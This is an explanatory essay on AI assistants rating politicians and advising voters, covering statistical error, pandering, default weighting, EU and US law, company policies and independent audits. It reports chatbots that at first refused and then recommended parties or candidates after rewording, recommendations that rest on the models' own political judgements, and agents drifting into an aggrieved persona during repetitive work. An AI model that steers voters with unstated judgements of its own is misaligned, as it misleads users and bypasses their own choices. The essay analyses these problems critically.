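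If the assistants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average score from a million of them is still off by about 7 points, which makes it no more reliable than the average from two independent assistants.

No one has published an estimate of ρ for scores of politicians, but it is probably well above zero. A few companies supply most of the models, so millions of users are often consulting the same one. Different models also draw on the same pages. States United found that Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of the links that ChatGPT and Google's AI search cited in its 2026 tests. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. These results suggest that switching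 to another company's model provides a less independent check than it seems to, although the 60% figure is not itself an estimate of ρ.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for heavy reliance on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who all rank job applicants with the same algorithm can end up hiring worse people than if each had used its own, less accurate judgement. Each employer has a good reason to switch to the algorithm, but together they lose the benefit of independent opinions. Something similar could happen in elections if many voters relied on the same model. A low score would hurt a candidate with all of them, whereas a candidate overlooked by one newspaper may still win another's endorsement.

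Because voters judge politicians by different standards, the same error can raise a politician's score for some voters and lower it for others. If every assistant misreads a bill that tightens gun laws as one that loosens them, a legislator who voted yes loses points with supporters of gun control and gains points with opponents. In an evenly divided district, these errors cancel out in the average score, so an auditor who checked only averages would miss them even though every voter got a wrong score. Other errors shift everyone's scores in the same direction, for example when assistants can't find half of a candidate's record.

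Errors do limited damage while few voters ask assistants for voting suggestions. Suppose 3% of voters ask for one, and one in ten of those switches candidates because of an error. If the errors are independent, the switches go both ways and roughly cancel, but if every switch goes from the same candidate to the same rival, the margin moves by 0.6 points, which would matter only in a very close race.

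### Assistants as monitors and proxies

Hall makes the hopeful case in *Building Political Superintelligence*. Voters don't have time to watch their representatives, so representatives can follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or get lazy. Hall wants each voter to have a "tireless, automated delegate" that follows school board and city council meetings, flags decisions that affect the voter, and tracks what representatives do between elections.

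Hall's evidence comes from newspapers. The economists James Snyder and David Strömberg compared congressional districts that fit inside a newspaper's sales area with districts that papers covered poorly because their boundaries didn't match those areas. Where coverage was better, voters knew more about their representative, and the representative worked harder and broke with the party more often. It is only a prediction that assistants would have the same effects. A newspaper story is public, so the politician reads it too and knows that constituents have seen it.

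The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) that elections revolve around a few issues, so representatives have to guess what voters want on everything else. A personal AI proxy could learn someone's views in detail and advise them on candidates, donations and ballot measures. Far more speculatively, they imagine proxies that vote on their owners' behalf, or a legislature in which millions of proxies debate laws.

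Schneier and Sanders would let a proxy infer a position from the user's past behaviour if the evidence is clear. As a safeguard, the proxy could predict the user's answer to a new question and then compare it with the user's actual answer. If 45 of 50 predictions are right, the user can expect about one mistake in ten on similar questions. That estimate may not hold for a new subject, and a user whose proxy has been right about taxes for a year may stop checking and miss a wrong prediction about policing.

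Hall's research group found that AI agents doing repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, which he calls preference drift. Reading 400 bills a session is repetitive work, so a long-running monitor might score the last bills differently from the first. Restarting the monitor with a clean context for each bill should prevent most of that. Hall is also concerned that agents are easy to fool, a problem that is harder to fix. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 451* that politicians might fund campaigns designed to sway voters' agents, much as some already try to sway chatbots.

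Schneier and Sanders worry most about the effect on voters. People form political views partly by discussing and arguing, and someone who leaves that to a proxy may lose the habit or start to accept the proxy's version of their opinions. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University similarly told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

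The BallotBot experiment is somewhat reassuring because the chatbot's users were less often confidently wrong. But BallotBot didn't score candidates or know the user's politics, and those are the features that concern Batista.

### Pandering

Closer monitoring can make politicians' decisions worse even when every score is accurate. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed how in a 2001 model of an elected executive who has better information than the public. The executive may pander, which they define as choosing a popular policy while expecting it to fail. This happens when the election is close enough for the choice to affect who wins and voters are unlikely to learn the policy's results before they vote.

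Here is a simplified example. A governor privately expects a popular policy to fail. Adopting it gives the governor a 60% chance of re-election. Rejecting it gives an 80% chance if voters find out before the election that the governor was right, and a 40% chance if they don't. If q is the probability that they find out, then

chance of re-election after rejecting the policy = 0.8 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q)

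This is above 60% only when q is above 0.5. Now suppose assistants immediately mark the governor down for defying public opinion, which cuts the 40% to 30%. The governor now benefits from rejecting the policy only when q is above 0.6, and so will pander in more cases.

Andrea Prat's 2005 paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* argues that seeing the results of an official's actions generally helps voters, but seeing only the actions can hurt them. An official who wants to look competent will do what people expect a competent official to do and ignore private information that points the other way. Voters then get worse decisions and, because officials all act alike, learn less about who is competent. Accountability scores mostly measure actions, so they provide the kind of transparency that can hurt voters.

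Assistants could also report results. Three years after a tax cut, an assistant could remind a voter that their legislator opposed it and that the state has since spent its reserves. In the governor's example, this raises q and makes pandering less attractive. But many results take longer than one term to appear, and people will dispute what caused them.

The argument also assumes that politicians know better than voters. Where they don't, following public opinion does no harm, and a score that pushes them to do so is working as intended. Matsusaka found that legislators usually follow their own ideology when it conflicts with district opinion, which suggests that ignoring voters is currently a bigger problem in American legislatures than pandering to them.

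There is some evidence that politicians pander. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found that American presidents' budget proposals matched public opinion more closely when an election was near. In the Vietnamese experiment, publicity made some delegates more timid. Neither study involved private scores.

### Compromise and public bargaining

David Stasavage argued in 2004 that representatives take tougher positions when the people they represent are watching, because conceding something early may make them look weak or disloyal. As a result, more negotiations fail. Secrecy makes agreement easier, but it also lets representatives give away things their voters care about. The convention that wrote the U.S. Constitution in 1787 met in secret. According to the historian Jared Sparks, James Madison said decades later that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if the debates had been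 public.

Many committee and council meetings are open to the public, but almost nobody attends. If assistants monitored all of them, as Hall hopes, members would have an audience and might move their real negotiations to phone calls and private offices.

Scores can also penalise good deals directly. Suppose rural voters badly want an irrigation project and mildly oppose a city transit line, while urban voters want the transit line and mildly oppose the irrigation project. Neither project can pass alone, so a rural and an urban legislator agree to support both as a package. If a rural voter's assistant counts each project equally, it gives the rural legislator 50 for supporting the package, because the voter wants one project and opposes the other. It would give the same score for opposing the package, so the legislator gets no credit for winning the irrigation project.

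An assistant would do better if it weighted each issue by how much the voter cared about it. If the voter gives irrigation ten points and transit three, supporting the package scores 77 (10 out of 13) and opposing it scores 23. A politician who compromises could therefore score better with a private assistant than on a public scorecard, which has to use the same weights for everyone. This works only if the assistant asks about priorities and the voter answers honestly. The assistant also has to compare the package with bills that could have passed, because any compromise will look bad next to a bill containing only irrigation.

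### The default rubric

Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, knew little about the dozens of local contests on her ballot. She photographed it and asked Claude whom to vote for, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Claude declined at first, but chatbots do sometimes recommend candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). A request like Taylor's gives no criteria for judging candidates, so if an assistant answers it, the criteria come from the company's defaults.

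Suppose candidate A scores 80 on the economy and 60 on the environment, and candidate B scores the reverse. If an assistant gives the economy 60% of the weight and the environment 40%, A gets 72 and B gets 68. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same amount. A newspaper's choice of weights would affect its own readers, but a popular assistant's default weights would affect every user who didn't state a priority, and a software update could reverse the advice overnight. Fact-checking wouldn't reveal an error, because both rankings are accurate for their weights.

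The companies also choose which sources their assistants use, and Batista told NPR that they don't disclose how. Hall describes this as an ownership problem. He doubts that an agent would always serve a voter who asked it to file a complaint against the company that runs it. He wants something like a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first, along with technology to detect violations.

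Defaults are hard to avoid, because an assistant has to do something when a user states no priorities. It can at least ask first. If the user has no answer, it can show that A leads under one weighting and B under the other, which leaves the choice to the voter, though the answer is less convenient. Competition between assistants also helps, provided that their defaults differ and voters can see what those defaults are.

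### Who gains and who loses

Assistants have far more to read about incumbents than about most challengers, and some chatbot answers already reflect that. Even so, accurate scores should help incumbents who vote as their constituents wish and hurt those who don't. Suppose a voter expects a typical challenger to agree with them on half of the issues. An incumbent with a personal score of 65 would look better than an unknown challenger, and an incumbent with 35 would look worse. Cautious voters may still prefer an incumbent with a score of 50 to an unknown challenger. Challengers who have served on a city council could also gain, because an assistant can read council minutes that no advocacy group has scored.

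Chatbots tend to name the two main parties' candidates and leave out the others, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. A candidate who is left out gets no score, however well their positions match the voter's.

Scores would probably strengthen primary voters more than the wider electorate, because a score adds the most information when the candidates share a party. Primaries are also smaller. If 500 people switch from one candidate to another, the margin moves by 5 points in a primary with 20,000 voters but by 0.7 points in a general election with 150,000. A legislator in a safe seat would have even more reason to please the party's primary voters. Assistants might weaken this effect by reminding people who usually skip primaries to vote.

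In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, against 4% of those aged 50 and over. In the May poll, 21% of voters of colour expected to use one to learn about candidates, compared with 12% of white voters. Younger Americans also vote less often than older ones, so if assistants make their users better informed or more likely to vote, they could narrow an existing inequality. But if the assistants mislead people, most of the harm will fall on the same groups.

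The voters whose choices a score could most easily change seem, for now, to be the least likely to ask for one. In Caucus AI's own poll, only 9% of voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress expected to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. This is a reason to doubt its suggestion that chatbots could decide close races because the groups most likely to use them have been among the most persuadable in recent elections.

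## Laws and company rules on AI ratings of politicians

A group that publishes a scorecard must follow tax, election and libel law, which legislators and judges developed for material that anyone can read. These laws are poorly suited to an AI assistant's answer to one voter, because no outsider sees the answer and the company behind the assistant may not have meant it to give voting advice. In most countries, the companies' own policies are the main limit on such answers.

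Brazil is an exception, because in March 2026 its electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson (2026) argues in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that the ban goes too far, since chatbots can help people who don't know enough about politics to get much from a party platform.

### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Companies may sell these systems, but they have to assess the risks, make sure the systems are accurate and provide for human oversight.

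The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for scheduling rallies. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task or improves something a person has already written. Systems that profile individuals can't use this exemption, so it probably isn't available to any assistant that matches candidates to a user's political views.

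These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on 24 July that delayed several deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for this category is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by the purpose its provider intended, regardless of its actual effect. An AI tool that asks voters for their views and names the closest party is high-risk, but one that uses a parliament's website to track what elected officials propose is not, because its main purpose is to inform. A traditional voting advice application with a fixed questionnaire and formula isn't covered because it isn't an AI system.

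A published AI scorecard could fall on either side of this line. A plain table of votes would probably count as information. A tool that put labels such as "Builder" and "Divider" on a voter's ballot just before an election would look much more like an attempt to influence votes. A publisher couldn't avoid the category by adding a human reviewer. Splitting the work between two models, one to describe bills and one to apply the rubric, wouldn't help either, because the Commission assesses linked systems as a whole.

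The position of general assistants is less clear. The draft excludes those with "sufficient safeguards", such as a chatbot that clearly tells users it can't give voting advice. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* takes this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, but criticises the draft for not saying so plainly. *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, an earlier analysis of the law, points out that the political party using a general model, not the model's developer, in principle decides whether the purpose is to influence an election. When a voter asks an assistant for advice, no party is involved, so on that reasoning it is hard to say whose intention counts.

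The Commission is due to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. It could settle much of this by saying whether a chatbot that refuses a request once and then complies has sufficient safeguards.

### American charities and advocacy groups

In the United States, the rules depend on who publishes the score. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support or oppose candidates. The Internal Revenue Service explained in 1978 how this applies to voter guides. A charity may publish the votes of every member of Congress on a wide range of subjects if it adds no opinion and the layout does not imply approval or disapproval. But a charity devoted to land conservation may not distribute a guide to incumbents' votes on that subject during a campaign, even if the guide contains no endorsement.

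In 1980 the agency allowed a charity to show in its newsletter whether each member had voted the way the charity wanted. The newsletter covered all incumbents, did not identify those running for re-election, and was sent after the session ended to only a few thousand people. It also warned readers about the limits of judging a member on selected votes.

A language model makes it easier for a charity to cover every subject, which the 1978 ruling favours. Scoring legislators against a party platform is riskier because the scores imply approval, especially if the charity promotes them widely before a primary. Neither ruling addresses a tool that gives each voter a different result.

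Advocacy organisations have more freedom than charities. The League of Conservation Voters and Club for Growth are 501(c)(4) groups, which may openly back candidates as long as this isn't their main activity, but their donors can't deduct contributions from their taxes. The charity rules don't apply to ordinary AI companies, and since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, corporations have been allowed to spend money supporting candidates independently of their campaigns. A company could therefore probably sell an assistant that openly favoured one party.

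### Who is liable for an invented vote

American courts give political opinion strong protection, and a grade of F is mostly opinion. Even a disputed reading of a bill is fairly well protected. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing the Ohio congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The accusation was based on his vote for Obamacare. Driehaus denied that the law funded abortion and filed a complaint under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. A federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in 2016, and his libel claim against the group also failed.

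An invented vote is different because it is a false statement of fact. If an index says a senator voted to cut veterans' benefits in a roll call that never took place, the senator can win a libel suit only by proving that the publisher knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. The Supreme Court set that standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and carelessly failing to check the model's work doesn't meet it. The senator's case becomes much stronger if the publisher receives the official record from the senator and still leaves the claim up. Publishers therefore have a legal as well as an ethical reason to correct errors quickly.

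When an AI assistant invents a politician's vote, it is unclear whose knowledge counts legally, since nobody at the company wrote or read the sentence. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but may not cover text that a company's own model writes. Courts haven't settled either question.

An early case concerned a false claim, generated by ChatGPT for a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A voter filling in a ballot might well believe a false claim about how a politician voted, so another court could decide differently.

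Politicians can sometimes get AI companies to act without suing. In late 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, and Google removed the model from its AI Studio website within days. A little-known challenger would probably have less influence with a company.

Libel law also does nothing about errors that flatter a politician. If a model falsely credits a senator with a vote that the public likes, it misleads voters, but the senator has no reason to complain.

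### What companies promise and what assistants do

In 2024 OpenAI said it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users explicitly asked. AI companies' more recent statements put more emphasis on balance and accuracy. Anthropic says Claude should give people who ask about politics balanced answers that help them reach their own conclusions without steering them towards a view, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026). Google told the BBC that it designed Gemini to present several points of view, and Microsoft said Copilot cites sources and encourages users to check details.

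The companies have also made plans for elections. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI gets election results from the Associated Press and voting information from Democracy Works. Anthropic uses 600 prompts, 300 of which are harmful requests, to test whether Claude follows its election policy. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI supports a federal bill against deceptive AI content about candidates. The bill covers people who knowingly spread such content, so it wouldn't apply to an honest but inaccurate score.

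In practice, assistants recommended candidates in 2026. Claude at first declined to tell Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who had photographed her ballot, whom to vote for. She then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for help voting strategically to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. In Georgia, ChatGPT resisted when Chris Johnson, a registered Republican, asked which candidate was the most libertarian. When he told it to use the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger.

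BBC Wales found the same pattern before the Welsh parliamentary election in May. In *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Summer describes how reporters posed as three fictional voters and asked six chatbots whom to support. Some refused at first, but after further prompting every chatbot recommended one or two parties to at least one voter. Most recommendations for the two voters with clear political beliefs were similar and fitted those beliefs.

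The third voter, Lauren, was a lorry driver who rented a flat and worried about the health service and the cost of living. ChatGPT suggested Labour or the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, while Grok suggested the right-wing party Reform UK.

Claude's advice to Taylor is easier to defend than the chatbots' advice to Lauren, because Taylor had said what she wanted and Claude worked out how she could get it. Lauren's details fitted several parties, so the chatbots had to make political judgements of their own. A company's policy should depend on whether the user has given the assistant enough information to base its advice on, not only on whether the answer names a candidate. A refusal that disappears when the user rewords the question mostly favours people who are good at prompting.

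### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A company that tries to be even-handed may still face pressure from officials who dislike the results. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, objecting to chatbots' answers to a prompt asking them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. According to American Thinker's *Show us the code* (2025), the prompt came from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that had tried it on six chatbots, one of which refused to answer.

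Missouri Attorney General Bailey complained in his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Donald Trump last despite his pro-Israel record, including moving the U.S. embassy to Jerusalem. He argued that companies that advertise neutral facts but distort them may be deceiving consumers under Missouri law. He demanded all their internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and an explanation of whether they treat political viewpoints differently. He also said they might lose their legal protection under Section 230.

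Bailey had a reasonable point that a company would be misleading its customers if it promised neutrality while secretly instructing its model to rank one politician last. But three answers to one prompt are poor evidence of secret instructions, and the prompt had no rubric. Bailey called the prompt a straightforward historical question and counted policy towards Israel as evidence. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the chatbots cited the slur "shylock" and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. Anyone ranking the presidents would first have to decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

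Critics said the letters were an attempt to control speech. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier said that a state may enforce consumer protection law but may not use the threat of enforcement to change how a company's products rank the president. The article cites *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association because of its politics. Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts, but the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

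Bailey left for the FBI in September 2025, and no lawsuit over the ranking appears to have followed. The letters may still have had an effect, because a company can quietly change its product to avoid trouble. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that legal rules matter little if companies have political reasons to appease officials. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply.

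If a company raised one president's ranking after such a letter, that president would gain an advantage over politicians who can't threaten the company, and voters would have no way of knowing. A label-swap test run before and after the complaint could reveal special treatment.

### The federal order on government-purchased AI

Later in July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Fortune (2025) reports that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. This exception seems to allow a model to score politicians against a rubric the user supplies. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to include the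 requirements in their contracts.

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency can reasonably insist on accurate software, and the order doesn't directly control what companies sell to the public. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may change everyone's answers to keep a government contract. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order because he thought the administration was using contracts to control their speech. The administration would also help decide what counts as "ideological", although its own members are among the politicians voters ask about.

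David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In November 2025 Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness and said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Political pressure can therefore lead companies to publish useful evidence as well as to censor themselves. But if companies design tests mainly to satisfy the government in power, the tests may measure only the biases that worry that government.

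### Independent audits

Erikson proposes that companies write policies on voting advice and that independent auditors check both the policies and the advice. An independent public agency could oversee this work, or universities and civil society groups could do it if governments or companies gave them money and data. Companies could also hire auditors themselves, as large platforms already must under the EU's Digital Services Act. That would be quick to arrange, but auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient.

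The Dutch data protection authority has shown that outsiders can find serious faults without a company's help. It tested four chatbots before the Dutch parliamentary election in October 2025 and found that one of the same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases. If the test voters had been spread evenly over the 15 parties Erikson mentions, those two should have come first about 13% of the time. The authority ran a second test before the municipal elections in March 2026 and found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones.

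An outside auditor can find a pattern like this but often can't explain it without access to several kinds of information.

| What the auditor needs to see | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The model version and the date of every update | Whether voters used the same product that the auditor tested |
| The company's hidden instructions, including any about named politicians | Whether it gives anyone special treatment |
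| The rubric or default weights | Whether another person could reproduce the score |
| The pages and votes the assistant retrieved | Whether an error came from the sources or the model |
| A sample of real conversations about voting | Whether the test questions resemble what users ask |
| Advertising deals and requests from officials | Who has tried to influence the answers |

The advertising deals matter because OpenAI is testing adverts in ChatGPT, and Erikson worries that chatbots could include sponsored political content in their answers. Real conversations are the hardest to share because they contain people's political opinions. The company could remove names and let the auditor examine the conversations on the company's computers, without taking copies.

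An auditor should also reword each question, since chatbots that refuse one version may answer another. Testing 100 simulated voters for each of 15 parties, with four wordings per voter, takes 6,000 conversations per chatbot. If a chatbot picks the right party for 80 of a party's 100 voters on one wording, the margin of error for that party is about 8 percentage points either way.

The results should list each kind of fault separately so that a company knows what to fix. In Forum AI's test, 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

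Much of this information resembles what Bailey demanded, so the auditor's powers need limits. An auditor should publish the tests in advance, apply them to politicians of every party and have no power to order a particular ranking. Officials who dispute a score could then submit evidence in public, as any voter could.
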